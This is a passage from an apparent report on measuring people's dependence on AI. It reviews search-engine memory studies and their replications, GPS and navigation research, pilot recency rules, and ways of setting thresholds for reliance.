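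The effect of cheating on the retention ratio depends on who cheats. Suppose that 35% of the people in both groups of the worked example secretly use AI on the final test and score 90. The comparison group's average rises from 68 to 75.7 and the other group's from 60 to 70.5. The ratio rises from 0.88 to 0.93, so the loss looks smaller. If only the comparison group cheats, the ratio falls to 0.79 and the loss looks larger.

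Comparing pupils' AI-assisted homework with their marks in supervised exams is no substitute for the experiment. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports much higher scores for assignments than for exams among the same students, but explains why the gap can't be attributed to AI. Assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, and students did better on coursework than in exams long before chatbots.

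The before and after tests should therefore be as alike as possible without repeating the same questions. A simple way is to write two versions, give each to half of the people at the start, and swap them at the end. If one version is harder, it will lower the scores of half the people at the start and the other half at the end, so the difference will largely cancel out.

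## What studies of search engines and GPS show about measuring tool dependence

Most trials that take AI away from people have lasted hours or weeks, so they can't show what years of use do. Researchers have studied search engines and satellite navigation (GPS) for much longer. Some of their best-known findings turned out weaker than they first looked, for reasons that also apply to studies of AI.

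### Four experiments on remembering with a computer

In *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), Sparrow, Liu and Wegner reported four experiments on whether people rely on computers to remember things for them.

In the first experiment, students answered a block of easy trivia questions and a block of hard ones, such as whether Benjamin Franklin gave piano lessons. After each block they saw words in red or blue and pressed a key to indicate the colour, while remembering a six-digit number. People tend to name a colour more slowly when the word catches their attention. The students were slower on computer words such as "Google" than on other words, especially after the hard questions. Sparrow and colleagues concluded that people who don't know an answer automatically think of the internet.

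The other three experiments tested memory for trivia statements that participants typed into a computer. In the second, some participants believed that the computer would save what they typed, and others that it would erase it. Those who expected it to be erased remembered more, and explicitly telling people to remember the statements made no significant difference. The third experiment tested whether people could recognise the statements and whether they knew what the computer had done with each one. People again recognised statements better when they believed the computer had erased them. In the fourth, the computer saved the statements in named folders, and people remembered the folders better than the statements.

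Sparrow and colleagues described the internet as a form of *transactive memory*, in which people remember who knows a thing instead of the thing itself. The British Psychological Society pointed out that the experiments didn't involve the internet, and that participants might have done the same if they had written the statements in a notebook or told them to a friend.

### Which results other researchers could repeat

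Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments from the two journals. They took the first experiment in each paper that reported a significant effect, which for Sparrow and colleagues was the one with the coloured words. They measured effects as correlations, where 0 means no effect and 1 a perfect relationship. The original effect was 0.368. The replication, with 234 people, found 0.050, which chance could easily explain.

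This replication also had problems. Sparrow and colleagues had not answered requests for their materials, so Camerer and colleagues rebuilt the experiment from the published description. They gave people one number to remember for a whole block of words, while the original study used a new number for each word. They also showed twice as many words and excluded trials on which people pressed the wrong key. The result was still negative when they analyzed only the first half of the words or included the trials with errors. They thought it implausible that the different memory task explained the failure to replicate, but could not rule it out.

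Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, repeated the experiment in Germany with changes to address these complaints. He used a new number for every word, showed each word only once, and replaced dated terms such as "Altavista" with ones such as "WhatsApp". In his main analysis of 89 people, the data were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. Yet 73% of those who answered a question about their habits said they would look up a hard trivia question online. People can evidently depend on the internet for answers without showing this effect, so a laboratory proxy may fail to detect actual dependence.

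Hesselmann also found faults in the original analysis. The paper gave the number of students as 46, but the original authors later said it was 69. Its main text reported the effect of hard questions for only four words, "Google" and "Yahoo" against "Target" and "Nike", and did not explain the choice. Each student saw each word only once per block, so a single slow key press could affect the results a good deal. Researchers testing people on AI answers could make the same mistake by picking out the most striking questions after seeing the results.

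The saving effect has replicated better, though not perfectly. McGill Office for Science and Society's *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated* describes a 2021 replication at the University of California, Santa Cruz. People remembered less of what the computer saved only if a practice run had first shown them that saving worked. Sparrow and colleagues had found the effect without a practice run, and nobody has explained why the replication needed one.

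*The cost of saving* reports that taking photos and screenshots impairs memory. In an experiment in *Digital amnesia*, people who took screenshots of artworks remembered them substantially worse than people who only looked. Taking a screenshot might also distract people from the picture, so these results don't show how much of the effect comes from expecting to see it again.

The paper's entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, *Google Effects on Memory*, lists a single replication and marks it as failed. It omits Hesselmann's study, and a reader could easily think the failure applies to all four experiments. Readers can also make the opposite mistake of reading too much into the experiments that held up. A later meta-analysis, also called *Google effects on memory*, claims in its introduction that people now forget information faster than they did before the internet. The saving experiments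 can't support that claim, even combined, because they compared people who expected a saved copy with people who didn't, not people today with people in the past.

### Forgetting a fact and losing an ability

In the saving experiments, people who expected the computer to erase a statement remembered it better than people who expected it to be saved. They could still remember when they thought they would need to. Similarly, a study that finds people remember less of a chatbot's answer than of a page they read would not show that they had become less able to remember, because they may not have bothered to remember something they could ask for again.

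Researchers could separate the habit from the ability by testing long-time chatbot users and similar non-users. Everyone would read 20 short answers. The researchers would tell half of each group that the answers would stay available and the other half that they would disappear. The scores in the table are invented.

| Group | Remembered when the answers stay | Remembered when the answers disappear |
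|---|---|---|
| People who don't use chatbots | 9 | 12 |
| Chatbot users who save effort | 6 | 12 |
| Chatbot users who have lost ability | 6 | 8 |

Many studies would measure just the first column, where both kinds of chatbot user look equally forgetful. Only the second column shows whether they can still remember when they have to.

Sparrow and colleagues' fourth experiment raises another problem for tests of memory. Someone who forgets a statement but knows which folder holds it can still get it back. Similarly, a woman who forgets whether she can take ibuprofen with her tablets has lost little if she remembers that the leaflet in the box has the answer. If she remembers only that the chatbot told her, she can ask it again, but it will write a new answer, which may differ. A tester should therefore ask people where they would look, and separately count those who name an outside source,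 those who name only the chatbot, and those who don't know.

The Santa Cruz replication suggests that people rely on a computer to remember things once they have seen that it works. If so, people may rely less on an unfamiliar chatbot in a laboratory than on the one they use every day, and a test with the unfamiliar one could understate their dependence. Testers should test people with the tools they normally use when possible.

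### Learning a route with GPS

Miola, Muffato and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of GPS in *GPS use and navigation ability* (2024). In one of the earliest, Ishikawa and colleagues (2008) had people find their way through a real environment with GPS, a map, or no aid. The GPS group reached their goals as well as the other two groups, but travelled further and stopped more often. Afterwards, they were worse than the group with no aid at estimating directions and drawing a map of where they had been.

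In a 2012 experiment by Münzer and colleagues, people with turn-by-turn instructions made fewer wayfinding errors than people with a map or compass, but learned the layout less well. Their performance with the tool was a poor guide to what they had learned, as it was for the Turkish pupils who practised mathematics with a chatbot.

The table gives Miola and colleagues' results for three outcomes. Environmental knowledge is what people remember about a place, such as its layout. Wayfinding is getting to a destination, and sense of direction is how people rate their own ability. The last column gives the average correlation between GPS use and each outcome across the 18 studies with usable figures.

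| Outcome | Experiments that gave people GPS | Studies that related people's GPS use to their scores | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental knowledge | 2 better with GPS, 2 worse, 2 no different | 5 worse | −0.18 |
| Wayfinding | 6 better with GPS, 2 worse, 1 no different | 1 better, 1 worse | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Sense of direction | None | 9 of 11 worse | −0.25 |

These correlations are small. With a correlation of −0.18, differences in GPS use account for about 3% of the differences in environmental knowledge. A correlation of −0.25 corresponds to about 6%. Miola and colleagues judged only seven of the 23 studies to have a low risk of bias.

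Eight of the nine experiments behind the seemingly reassuring wayfinding result tested people while they were still using GPS, so they show how useful GPS is, not whether people can manage without it. The ninth, by Fajnerová and colleagues, tested people before and after they used GPS and found no effect. Averaging tests taken with AI and tests taken without it would likewise obscure whether people can manage without AI.

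### When poor navigators choose GPS

The studies that relate GPS use to environmental knowledge all found that heavier users did worse, but the experiments disagree. A possible reason is that people who get lost easily use GPS more. Miola and colleagues raise this possibility, according to PsyPost's *Use of GPS might reduce environmental knowledge and sense of direction*.

Comparing heavy and light GPS users can be misleading if poor navigators use GPS more. Suppose 100 good navigators score 80 on a test without GPS, 100 poor navigators score 60, and GPS has no effect on anyone's ability. If 30 of the good navigators and 70 of the poor ones use GPS heavily, the heavy users will average 66 and the light users 74. A researcher who compared the two groups would find an eight-point gap and might blame GPS for it.

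Causation may also run in both directions if weak navigators use GPS more and then get less practice. The experiments don't rule out harm from GPS either, because most of them tested how people learned one place in a short time, and years of use could have effects that brief use doesn't.

Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers on navigation tasks in virtual environments. Drivers with more lifetime GPS experience had worse spatial memory when they had to find their way without it. Three years later the researchers retested 13 of them, and spatial memory had declined more in those who had used GPS more since the first test.

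A follow-up like this is better evidence about cause than a single test, but 13 people is a very small sample. With a hypothetical correlation of −0.6 in a sample this size, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.07 to −0.87. It is also possible that people whose navigation was already getting worse turned to GPS more during the three years.

Some of Dahmani and Bohbot's other results count against the idea that poor navigators simply choose GPS. Drivers' lifetime GPS experience was not significantly related to how they rated their own sense of direction. But drivers who scored higher on a scale of GPS dependence did rate their sense of direction lower, so the result depends on whether researchers measure experience or dependence.

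The same self-selection problem affects a 2024 BMJ study of deaths from Alzheimer's disease among taxi and ambulance drivers. If these drivers die of the disease less often, the work may protect them, or people with a failing sense of direction may avoid the job or leave it early. Occupation also doesn't show how much a person used GPS, so comparing deaths by occupation can't show whether GPS does harm.

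For AI, the equivalent risk is that people who find reading or research hard turn to chatbots first. Heavy chatbot users could then do worse at tracing sources in a survey even if chatbots had not affected anyone's skill, so random assignment or a baseline measurement is important.

### What people's reports of their use can measure

Four of the five studies that linked GPS use to worse environmental knowledge relied on self-reported use. One of them measured it with a single question about how often participants used GPS to navigate when travelling.

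Errors in self-reported use can hide a real effect. Suppose actual use correlates at −0.30 with a test score, and reported use correlates at 0.5 with actual use. If the reporting errors are unrelated to people's ability, a study based on the reports will find a correlation of only about −0.15.

The errors can also create a correlation. If someone thinks she is hopeless with directions, that self-image may lead her both to rate her sense of direction low and to give a high estimate of her GPS use. This may partly explain why Miola and colleagues found the strongest correlation for sense of direction, since people usually rated that themselves too.

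Even an accurate count of how often people use a tool may not show how much they depend on it. Topete, He and colleagues (2024) note in *How is GPS used?* that there is little research on the way people use GPS. Of two drivers who use it every day, one may only check the traffic on a route she knows while the other follows the spoken directions at every turn, so only the first has to think about where she is going.

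Hejtmánek and colleagues measured use more directly, with an eye tracker. People who spent longer looking at a GPS-like map did worse at pointing to places and placing them on a map. Eye tracking avoids relying on people's memory or self-image, but people who were already confused may have looked at the map more, so the study did not establish whether using the map caused the worse performance.

People may be even less able to report their use of AI, because they now see AI answers they didn't ask for. Few participants in Agarwal and Sen's experiment noticed when the extension hid Google's summaries, so they would struggle to say how many they read in a week. Researchers should record AI use with people's permission, including what kind of question they asked and whether they tried to answer it first, and use questionnaires only to ask what people think about their use.

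### A checklist for studies of AI dependence

The same six questions can be asked of any claim that a tool makes people dependent. The table applies them to the claim that GPS use worsens spatial memory, with Dahmani and Bohbot's three-year follow-up as the evidence.

| Question | Dahmani and Bohbot's follow-up |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers record how people used the tool? | No. Drivers reported their own use. |
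| Can they rule out that weaker skills led people to use it more? | No. Drivers chose how much to use GPS, and many had used it before the first test. |
| Did they test people without the tool but with their other aids? | In part. Drivers went without GPS, but virtual tasks can't show how they would manage with street signs and passers-by. |
| Did they check whether the effect lasted beyond one session? | Yes, over three years. |
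| Did they test enough people to tell a real loss from chance? | No. Only 13 people came back. |
| Has another team found the same thing? | Not over time. Other studies found that heavy users do worse, but Miola and colleagues found no other three-year follow-up. |

The follow-up gives some reason to suspect that GPS weakens spatial memory, but it doesn't justify telling drivers that it does. A stronger study would randomly assign some drivers to follow turn-by-turn instructions and others to plan their routes on a map for several months. It would record how they navigated and test everyone without GPS at the start, at the end, and some weeks later. The closest to this is a three-month study by Fajnerová and colleagues, which found no effect on how well people navigated or estimated directions, but Miola and colleagues rated its risk of bias as high.

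## Rules that make pilots and navigators keep unaided skills

Other people's lives depend on the skills of pilots and ship's officers, so regulators often hold them to a *recency rule*, which says that a person must have used a skill within a set period. Drivers who rely on GPS don't have to show that they can still read a map. Some recency rules are law and others are only advice, and neither kind always involves working without automation.

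### What the law requires

The best-known example covers instrument flying, in which pilots who can't see the ground or the horizon rely on cockpit displays. *§ 61.57 Recent flight experience* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires a pilot to have done three tasks in the six calendar months before the month of the flight. She must have flown six instrument approaches (descents towards a runway by instruments), practised holding (circling in a set pattern while waiting), and intercepted and followed courses using electronic navigation systems. She can do these tasks in a simulator, or in clear weather with a device that blocks her view outside.

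If she last did these tasks in January, she may fly on instruments until the end of July. From August, she has to do the tasks again in a simulator or in clear weather before she may do so. If she hasn't done them by the end of the following January, she has to pass a proficiency check with an instructor, an examiner or another authorised person.

An automated aid can help the pilot with nearly all of this, and the third task requires one. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, has said in a legal interpretation that pilots may log flying time as the person handling the controls while the autopilot is on. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, infers in *Logging flight time and instrument experience when the autopilot is engaged* that approaches flown on autopilot count towards the six required. This is the association's reading, not a ruling,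 but the regulation doesn't require pilots to fly the approaches by hand. A pilot could probably satisfy this practice requirement for years while the autopilot did much of the flying.

A less well-known rule in the same regulation is more relevant to measuring independence. Pilots who carry passengers while using night vision goggles must either have passed a check or, in the previous two calendar months, have switched from goggles to unaided sight and back three times and completed other tasks. Practising the switch makes sense, since people in the AI trials struggled when they lost access to their assistant.

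The eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* requires airline pilots to make three takeoffs and landings every 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly, but doesn't mention the autopilot. A pilot who misses the deadline has to make three more while a check pilot observes, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. Under the FAA's *§ 121.441 Proficiency checks*, captains must also pass a check every 12 months and complete a check or simulator course every six months. Pilots who fail a check can't fly for the airline until they pass. The check includes at least one approach flown by hand with an engine out.

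The eCFR's *§ 121.423 Pilots* also requires airline pilots to practice hand flying in a simulator every 24 months, with exercises such as slow flight, flight without reliable airspeed readings, and instrument departures and arrivals.

An international treaty, the convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers (STCW), requires officers who will take charge of a navigational watch on larger seagoing ships to show that they can find the ship's position from the sun and stars. Guidance attached to the convention allows them to use an electronic almanac and software for the calculations, but they still have to measure the angles with a sextant. They must renew their certificates every five years, but they can do so on the strength of general sea service, even if they haven't taken a star sight since they qualified.

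### What regulators only advise

The FAA also wants pilots to fly by hand more often in normal service, but it recommends this rather than requiring it. *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a one-page FAA safety notice, encouraged airlines to give pilots chances to do so when the workload is low. Three months later, the European regulator, EASA, issued a similar non-mandatory bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2013). The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) suggested that pilots should at least periodically fly the whole departure and arrival by hand, and perhaps the entire flight. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a guide for airlines, repeats this advice and states that it does not have the force of law.

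The 2017 notice defines flying "by hand" loosely. It counts any flying in which the pilot manually controls the aircraft's attitude or its thrust, with or without a *flight director*, a display that shows the pilot which way to move the controls. One combination it recommends is leaving the autopilot on and managing only the thrust manually. A pilot could follow this advice and rarely have to work out from the basic instruments how to move the controls.

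Both the notice and the guide tell airlines to avoid quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless they have scientific evidence for the number. They recommend letting captains decide case by case, taking account of weather, traffic and tiredness. With a quota, a tired pilot might fly by hand in poor conditions to reach the number before the month ended. But without a minimum, an airline has a harder time finding out whether a particular pilot practises at all.

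| Rule | Status | What it asks for | May automation help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US instrument recency | Binding | Six approaches, holding and following courses in six months | Yes, probably including the autopilot |
| Airline takeoffs and landings | Binding | Three of each in 90 days | The rule doesn't say |
| Airline proficiency check | Binding | For captains, a yearly check, plus a check or simulator course every six months | Yes, except that pilots must control at least one approach by hand |
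| Airline manoeuvre training | Binding | Simulator exercises every 24 months | Pilots must control several of the manoeuvres by hand |
| STCW star navigation | Binding | Showing the skill to obtain a certificate | Software may do the calculations |
| FAA and EASA notices, FAA guide | Advice | Flying by hand when conditions allow | Yes, in the FAA's version, which includes flying with the flight director |

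### Two accidents and what they show

In June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, entered cloud over the Atlantic at night. According to the 2012 final report of France's accident investigation bureau, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The crew never recognised the stall, and all 228 people on board died. The bureau found that the two co-pilots had not been trained to fly the aircraft manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

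Asiana flight 214 struck a sea wall short of the runway in San Francisco in July 2013, and three passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2014 that the pilot flying had unintentionally switched off automatic airspeed control. The crew failed to notice how slow the aircraft had become and tried to abandon the landing too late. The board recommended that Asiana give its pilots more manual flying. It also blamed the complexity of the automation and the way Boeing and Asiana had explained it, so hand-flying practice would have addressed only part of the problem.

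These two crashes did not directly prompt all of the guidance. The FAA published its first notice six months before the Asiana crash, citing an analysis of flight data that had found an increase in manual handling errors, and the notice mentions no accident. The 2022 guide refers in general terms to studies of accidents and incidents, and Werfelman (2022), in *New Guidance for Flight Path Management*, reports that the FAA cited persistent "vulnerabilities" in how crews manage automation. The link with Air France 447 is closest in simulator training, where loss of reliable airspeed is now a required exercise. SAFE's *GA Extended Envelope Training Required for Airlines* (2019) quotes the FAA's explanation that pilots need manual handling skill to prevent stalls and loss of control.

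The Air France pilots knew that the autopilot had disconnected and had to fly without it, while the Asiana pilots wrongly believed that a system was controlling their speed. People who use AI intermediaries sometimes lose access to them, as Colin did when his chatbot went down, but more often they are like the Asiana pilots, using a system that looks normal and is wrong.

### Hands remember better than minds

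Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, most of them in automated aircraft. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use and counted errors large enough to matter in service, such as straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

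Hand control held up fairly well, although only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with all the aids off. During the arrival phase, they missed 4 of 48 speed targets on autopilot, 11 of 48 when they steered by hand with the flight director, and 7 of 48 when they had neither. These differences were not statistically significant, but with so few pilots the study could easily have missed a moderate loss.

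The pilots did much worse on the thinking tasks. They had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, which all 16 had learned to do and none still practised. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, so they remembered how the equipment worked. But they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the published minimum height, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without making any of the errors the study tracked.

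The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns pilots about faulty instruments, then introduced faults. When an altimeter gave a false reading, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong. Only 11 were seen to check the other altimeters, which were working, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude, including all five who had not checked. People who feel uneasy about a chatbot's answer may likewise fail to check it. A test of checking should therefore record both whether people notice a problem and what they do next.

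In another exercise, every airspeed reading was false, and 15 of the 16 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off. Fourteen lowered the nose in response, but only five added thrust.

Casner and colleagues think the decline depends on what pilots do while the automation is working. They asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about, and those whose minds wandered more often made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. If they are right, watching the computer closely might preserve some of the skill that doing the work used to preserve. With 16 pilots, however, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.1 and 0.8, and a pilot who was less alert that day would both daydream more and make more mistakes.

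The study also had no baseline from before the pilots flew automated aircraft and no comparison group of pilots who had never flown them, so it can't be used to calculate a retention ratio. Its finding that the thinking tasks declined most is more believable because an older study with a different design found the same pattern. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 study in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them flying, and tested them again after four months. The pilots' instrument scanning and control had barely declined, but they were significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of steps and doing mental calculations.

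Evidence on how well recent practice predicts performance is mixed. Ebbatson and colleagues reported in 2010 that airline pilots' manual handling was related to how much they had flown recently. Casner and colleagues found similar signs of rustiness, but the practice their pilots reported did not significantly predict how well they flew the arrival or the approach. Pilots who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed. The researchers suggest that airline training may cover only a few familiar failures. The study relied on 16 pilots' recollections of their own practice, which are a crude measure, so the lack of a link doesn't show that practice is useless.

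### Where the six months come from

Research supports a shorter limit for instrument flying than for flying in good weather, but six months may not be the point at which skills fade too far. Casner and colleagues see the early research reflected in US law, which lets pilots go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good weather, but allows only six months under the more mentally demanding instrument rules.

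Mengelkoch and colleagues tested their pilots after four months and found a significant loss of skill. Their result could justify a three-month limit just as well as the six-month limit in § 61.57. To find when performance drops below a safe standard, a study would have to test both ordinary and recently trained pilots after several different gaps. The text of § 61.57 gives no reason for six months or for six approaches.

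The six-month figure also fits a habit of choosing convenient calendar periods. Captains of charter and commuter aircraft must pass an instrument check every six months under the eCFR's *§ 135.297 Pilot in command*, and airline captains return for a check or a course at the same interval. Other rules use 90 days or 24 months. Research most likely helped to put the skills in order, while the six-month period probably came from custom and convenience. The FAA has held airlines to a stricter standard, telling them not to set hand-flying quotas without scientific evidence.

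A customary number can still be useful. It is easy to remember, and a pilot who has flown six recent approaches is probably better prepared than one who has flown none. But people designing a rule for AI users shouldn't copy the six-month period in the belief that it came from measurements.

### Bringing back the sextant

The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation in the late 1990s, when GPS had made it look obsolete. In 2015 it brought back brief lessons. Officials said officers needed a backup because an enemy could interfere with GPS or with the computers that ships depend on.

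The Academy argued that GPS might fail for every ship at once, for reasons no officer could control. It did not base the change on evidence that its graduates were navigating badly. The argument can hold even if, as Sharma and colleagues maintain, losing star navigation doesn't disempower anyone by itself, because it doesn't depend on how well officers manage while GPS works. Someone could make the same case for keeping a few people in a council office who can find planning rules without a chatbot, before any study showed that clerks were getting worse.

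The lessons may not preserve the skill. Fixing a position by the stars takes a long series of remembered steps, the kind of knowledge that faded within four months in the 1971 experiment. Officers who learn the method once and never use it will probably need the manual when GPS fails. That may be enough on a ship with a sextant, an almanac and a few hours to spare, but a pilot whose aircraft is about to stall has no time to consult a manual.

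### What a workable rule contains

The binding aviation rules share five features. The table shows them in the instrument rule and in an invented rule for clerks such as Marta and Colin, who write to residents about planning deadlines.

| Feature | US instrument rule | Invented rule for council clerks |
|---|---|---|
| A named skill | Flying approaches, holding, following courses | Tracing a deadline to the official notice without AI |
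| A minimum amount of practice | Six approaches, plus the other tasks | Three deadlines |
| A time limit | Six calendar months | Three months |
| A test after a lapse | A proficiency check, once the lapse has lasted more than six months | Three new deadlines, marked by the planning officer |
| Someone able to enforce it | The FAA, which can suspend a pilot's licence | The council, which can stop a clerk from signing deadline letters |

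Under such a rule, Colin would find out on a quiet afternoon that he doesn't know which regulation applies, rather than after posting a wrong date to forty households. The numbers in the last column are guesses, and better ones would depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

The rule also has to say whether people may use the aid, which the instrument rule leaves unclear. If the council required clerks to "check three deadlines", Colin could ask the chatbot to check them. The rule needs to be clear about other details of what counts, too. The FAA published *Logging Instrument Approach Procedures (IAP)*, a notice on when pilots may log an approach, after pilots asked for clarification.

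A fixed exercise also becomes easy to rehearse. The FAA's guide warns that well-known, repetitive exercises may not show a pilot's true skill, and recommends adding unexpected ones. For the clerks, this means using different kinds of planning application each time and including some deadlines that the chatbot gets wrong.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Aviation rules work because pilots need a licence and a regulator can take it away. Nobody needs a licence to ask a chatbot about ibuprofen, and requiring one would do more harm than good, since people who struggle to read medical leaflets may gain most from a plain answer. Such rules can therefore be enforced only where somebody already controls who may do the work, as hospitals do with nurses and councils do with clerks. Nobody can enforce a standard for everyone else, but researchers can measure how many people still have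 a skill, and schools and libraries can offer practice.

Epistemic independence also involves several skills. Even instrument flying requires both handling the controls and keeping track of the flight, and these skills fade at different speeds. Finding things out involves more separate skills, since someone who can find the right drug leaflet may not know how to trace a claim about crime figures. Casner and colleagues found that pilots' practice with some instrument faults did not help them with others, which is a reason to doubt that a drill in one subject will protect skills in the rest. An employer can get round this by naming the few questions that matter in a particular job, but a rule for the general public would have to choose among thousands.

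The most serious difference is that people who rely on AI often have no clear moment of failure. An aircraft flying too slowly sets off a warning, and after a crash, investigators recover a recording of what the pilots did. The FAA could detect a rise in handling errors because airlines collect flight data. A patient who believes a wrong answer about her tablets may feel slightly unwell for months and never connect the two. The chatbot company may have a record of the conversation but doesn't know what she did next. A regulator setting a time limit for checking skills would have few accidents to learn from and would depend on seeded-error tests to produce visible failures.

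Rules for AI users would be easier to follow in one respect, because unaided practice is easier to arrange. Pilots need an expensive simulator to practise an engine failure, and suitable weather and traffic to hand fly on a real route. Colin could trace a deadline at his desk in ten minutes, on a letter he had to write anyway, and a mistake would put nobody at risk.

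## Setting thresholds

The invented rule for council clerks called for three deadlines every three months, and both numbers were guesses. Anyone who wants to act on an indicator of independence has to choose such numbers. A *threshold* is the value of an indicator at which someone must look closer (the alert level) or act (the action level). By late 2026, no government, standards body or AI developer appears to have adopted a threshold for how far people may rely on AI for information. Existing thresholds count users or hours, or concern emotional attachment.

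### What regulators and developers have adopted

The European Union's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reports that ChatGPT joined the list on 31 August 2026, as a search engine. It had reported 159 million monthly users, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. The threshold measures only reach, so 45 million careful users like Marta would count the same as 45 million like Colin. OpenAI has until January 2027 to assess and reduce risks to elections, public security and users' well-being, among others. A thorough assessment could cover whether people can check the chatbot's answers, but the Commission's list of risks doesn't mention this.

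China's rules on human-like chatbots, in force since 15 July 2026, require a reminder after more than two hours of continuous use and a pop-up message when a user shows signs of dependency, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2026). But time of use doesn't show whether a user checks the answers, since someone can spend two hours comparing them with a textbook or accept a wrong drug dose in ten seconds.

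Other lawmakers have defined the threshold in words instead of numbers. The European Commission's proposed KIDS Act would ban chatbots open to children from simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, objects that nobody can say clearly where attachment turns into dependency. According to Scary Mommy's *New York’s New AI Law Prohibits Bots From Dangerous Behaviors With Minors*, a New York law signed in October 2026 also bars chatbots from building emotional dependency in minors, with fines of up to $25,000.

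OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions stricter thresholds on emotional reliance for users under 18 than for adults. These limit what the model may write, not how much a user may depend on it. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, is more relevant to reliance on AI for information. It says organisations should define when staff question or verify AI output and should reassess reliance periodically, but its eight measures against over-reliance and deskilling contain no numbers.

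*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) explains that a numerical threshold for emotional reliance is hard to choose because someone would have to decide how much comfort from an AI is too much. The paper instead looks for patterns, such as use that becomes compulsive or shuts out other people. Similarly, when Sharma and colleagues classified conversations, they did not count long, intensive or wide-ranging use as dependency by itself. Overreliance on information is easier to identify, because a person who accepts a wrong answer has relied too much on that occasion. Whoever sets a threshold still has to decide how many such occasions, or how many such people, are cause for concern.

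### Five bases for a threshold

The simplest threshold is a minimum competence that everyone in a group must have, such as being able to find the official leaflet for a medicine within ten minutes. This needs no comparison group, and it covers people who never learned the skill as well as people who lost it. But a low score may result from poor schooling rather than AI. A minimum can also miss a skilled person's decline. A nurse who used to notice 95% of wrong doses and now notices 75% would still pass if the minimum were 70%.

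Padmakumar and colleagues show how to derive a limit on AI use from a minimum competence. They set the minimum score on questions about developers' own programs at 0.33, the mark for a partially correct answer. They then looked for the offloading score above which developers tended to fall short. The 0.33 was only an illustration, and they suggest basing the minimum on programmers who do well over the long term. Their limit also didn't fit the developers who offloaded a lot and still understood their code, including one with an offloading score of 0.65.

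A *tolerated loss* is the largest fall in unaided performance that the people setting the threshold will accept, compared with similar people who don't use AI. It isolates the effect of AI better than a minimum does. Medical researchers use the same method to decide whether a cheaper treatment is close enough to the standard one. But the comparison group may change. If each generation of users may lose 7 points compared with the one before, an average of 68 can fall to 61 and then to 54 without any generation exceeding the limit. Non-users may also become rare or unusual. Recording a baseline now and keeping it fixed would stop the threshold from drifting down, but it wouldn't solve the shortage of non-users.

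A recency requirement, like the six-month rule for instrument flying, is easy to enforce because an employer needs only a log of who practised and when. But a log doesn't measure skill, so an employer can pass someone who practises badly twice a year and fail someone who may still be good after a year without practice.

A limit on how concentrated a person's information sources are could be borrowed from merger control. Competition authorities square each firm's percentage market share and add the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, which corresponds to about 5.6 equally used sources. Someone who gets her information from four channels in shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% scores 3,000, so applying this limit to individuals would flag most people. It would also flag a patient who asks one pharmacist about everything,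 even if that pharmacist is excellent.

The guidelines' limit on increases in the score would be more useful. They presume a merger is harmful if it raises the score by more than 100 in a highly concentrated market, though the companies can rebut this. The increase equals twice the product of the two companies' shares. Suppose a woman gets 30% of her information from a chatbot and 20% from search summaries, and the search company starts using the chatbot's model. Her score rises by 2 × 30 × 20, or 1,200, although her habits haven't changed. A regulator could use this calculation to decide which deals between AI companies to examine.

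The last basis is recovery time. Under rules in force since March 2022, UK banks must identify the services whose failure could cause intolerable harm to customers or the financial system. For each service, they must set an *impact tolerance*, the most disruption it can suffer before the harm becomes intolerable, measured at least partly in time. Each bank chooses its own limit, but regulators require it to justify the choice and test whether it could stay within the limit in severe but plausible circumstances.

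A council could likewise require its clerks to be sending deadline letters again within two working days of losing their chatbot. An office where everyone waits, as Colin did, would fail a three-day test without it. The council could rely on AI as much as it liked, provided someone could take over. This basis for a threshold is weaker when the AI keeps running but gives wrong answers, because nobody knows there is anything to recover from. The council would also need to limit how long a mistake can go uncorrected. For a letter like Colin's, a correction by day fourteen would still leave residents a week to object.

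For individuals, a threshold based on minimum competence is the easiest to defend, because it specifies something they need to be able to do. Recovery time suits organisations better, since one capable colleague can cover for several others. A tolerated loss is most useful for finding out whether AI caused a decline.

### When a study cannot settle whether a loss is too large

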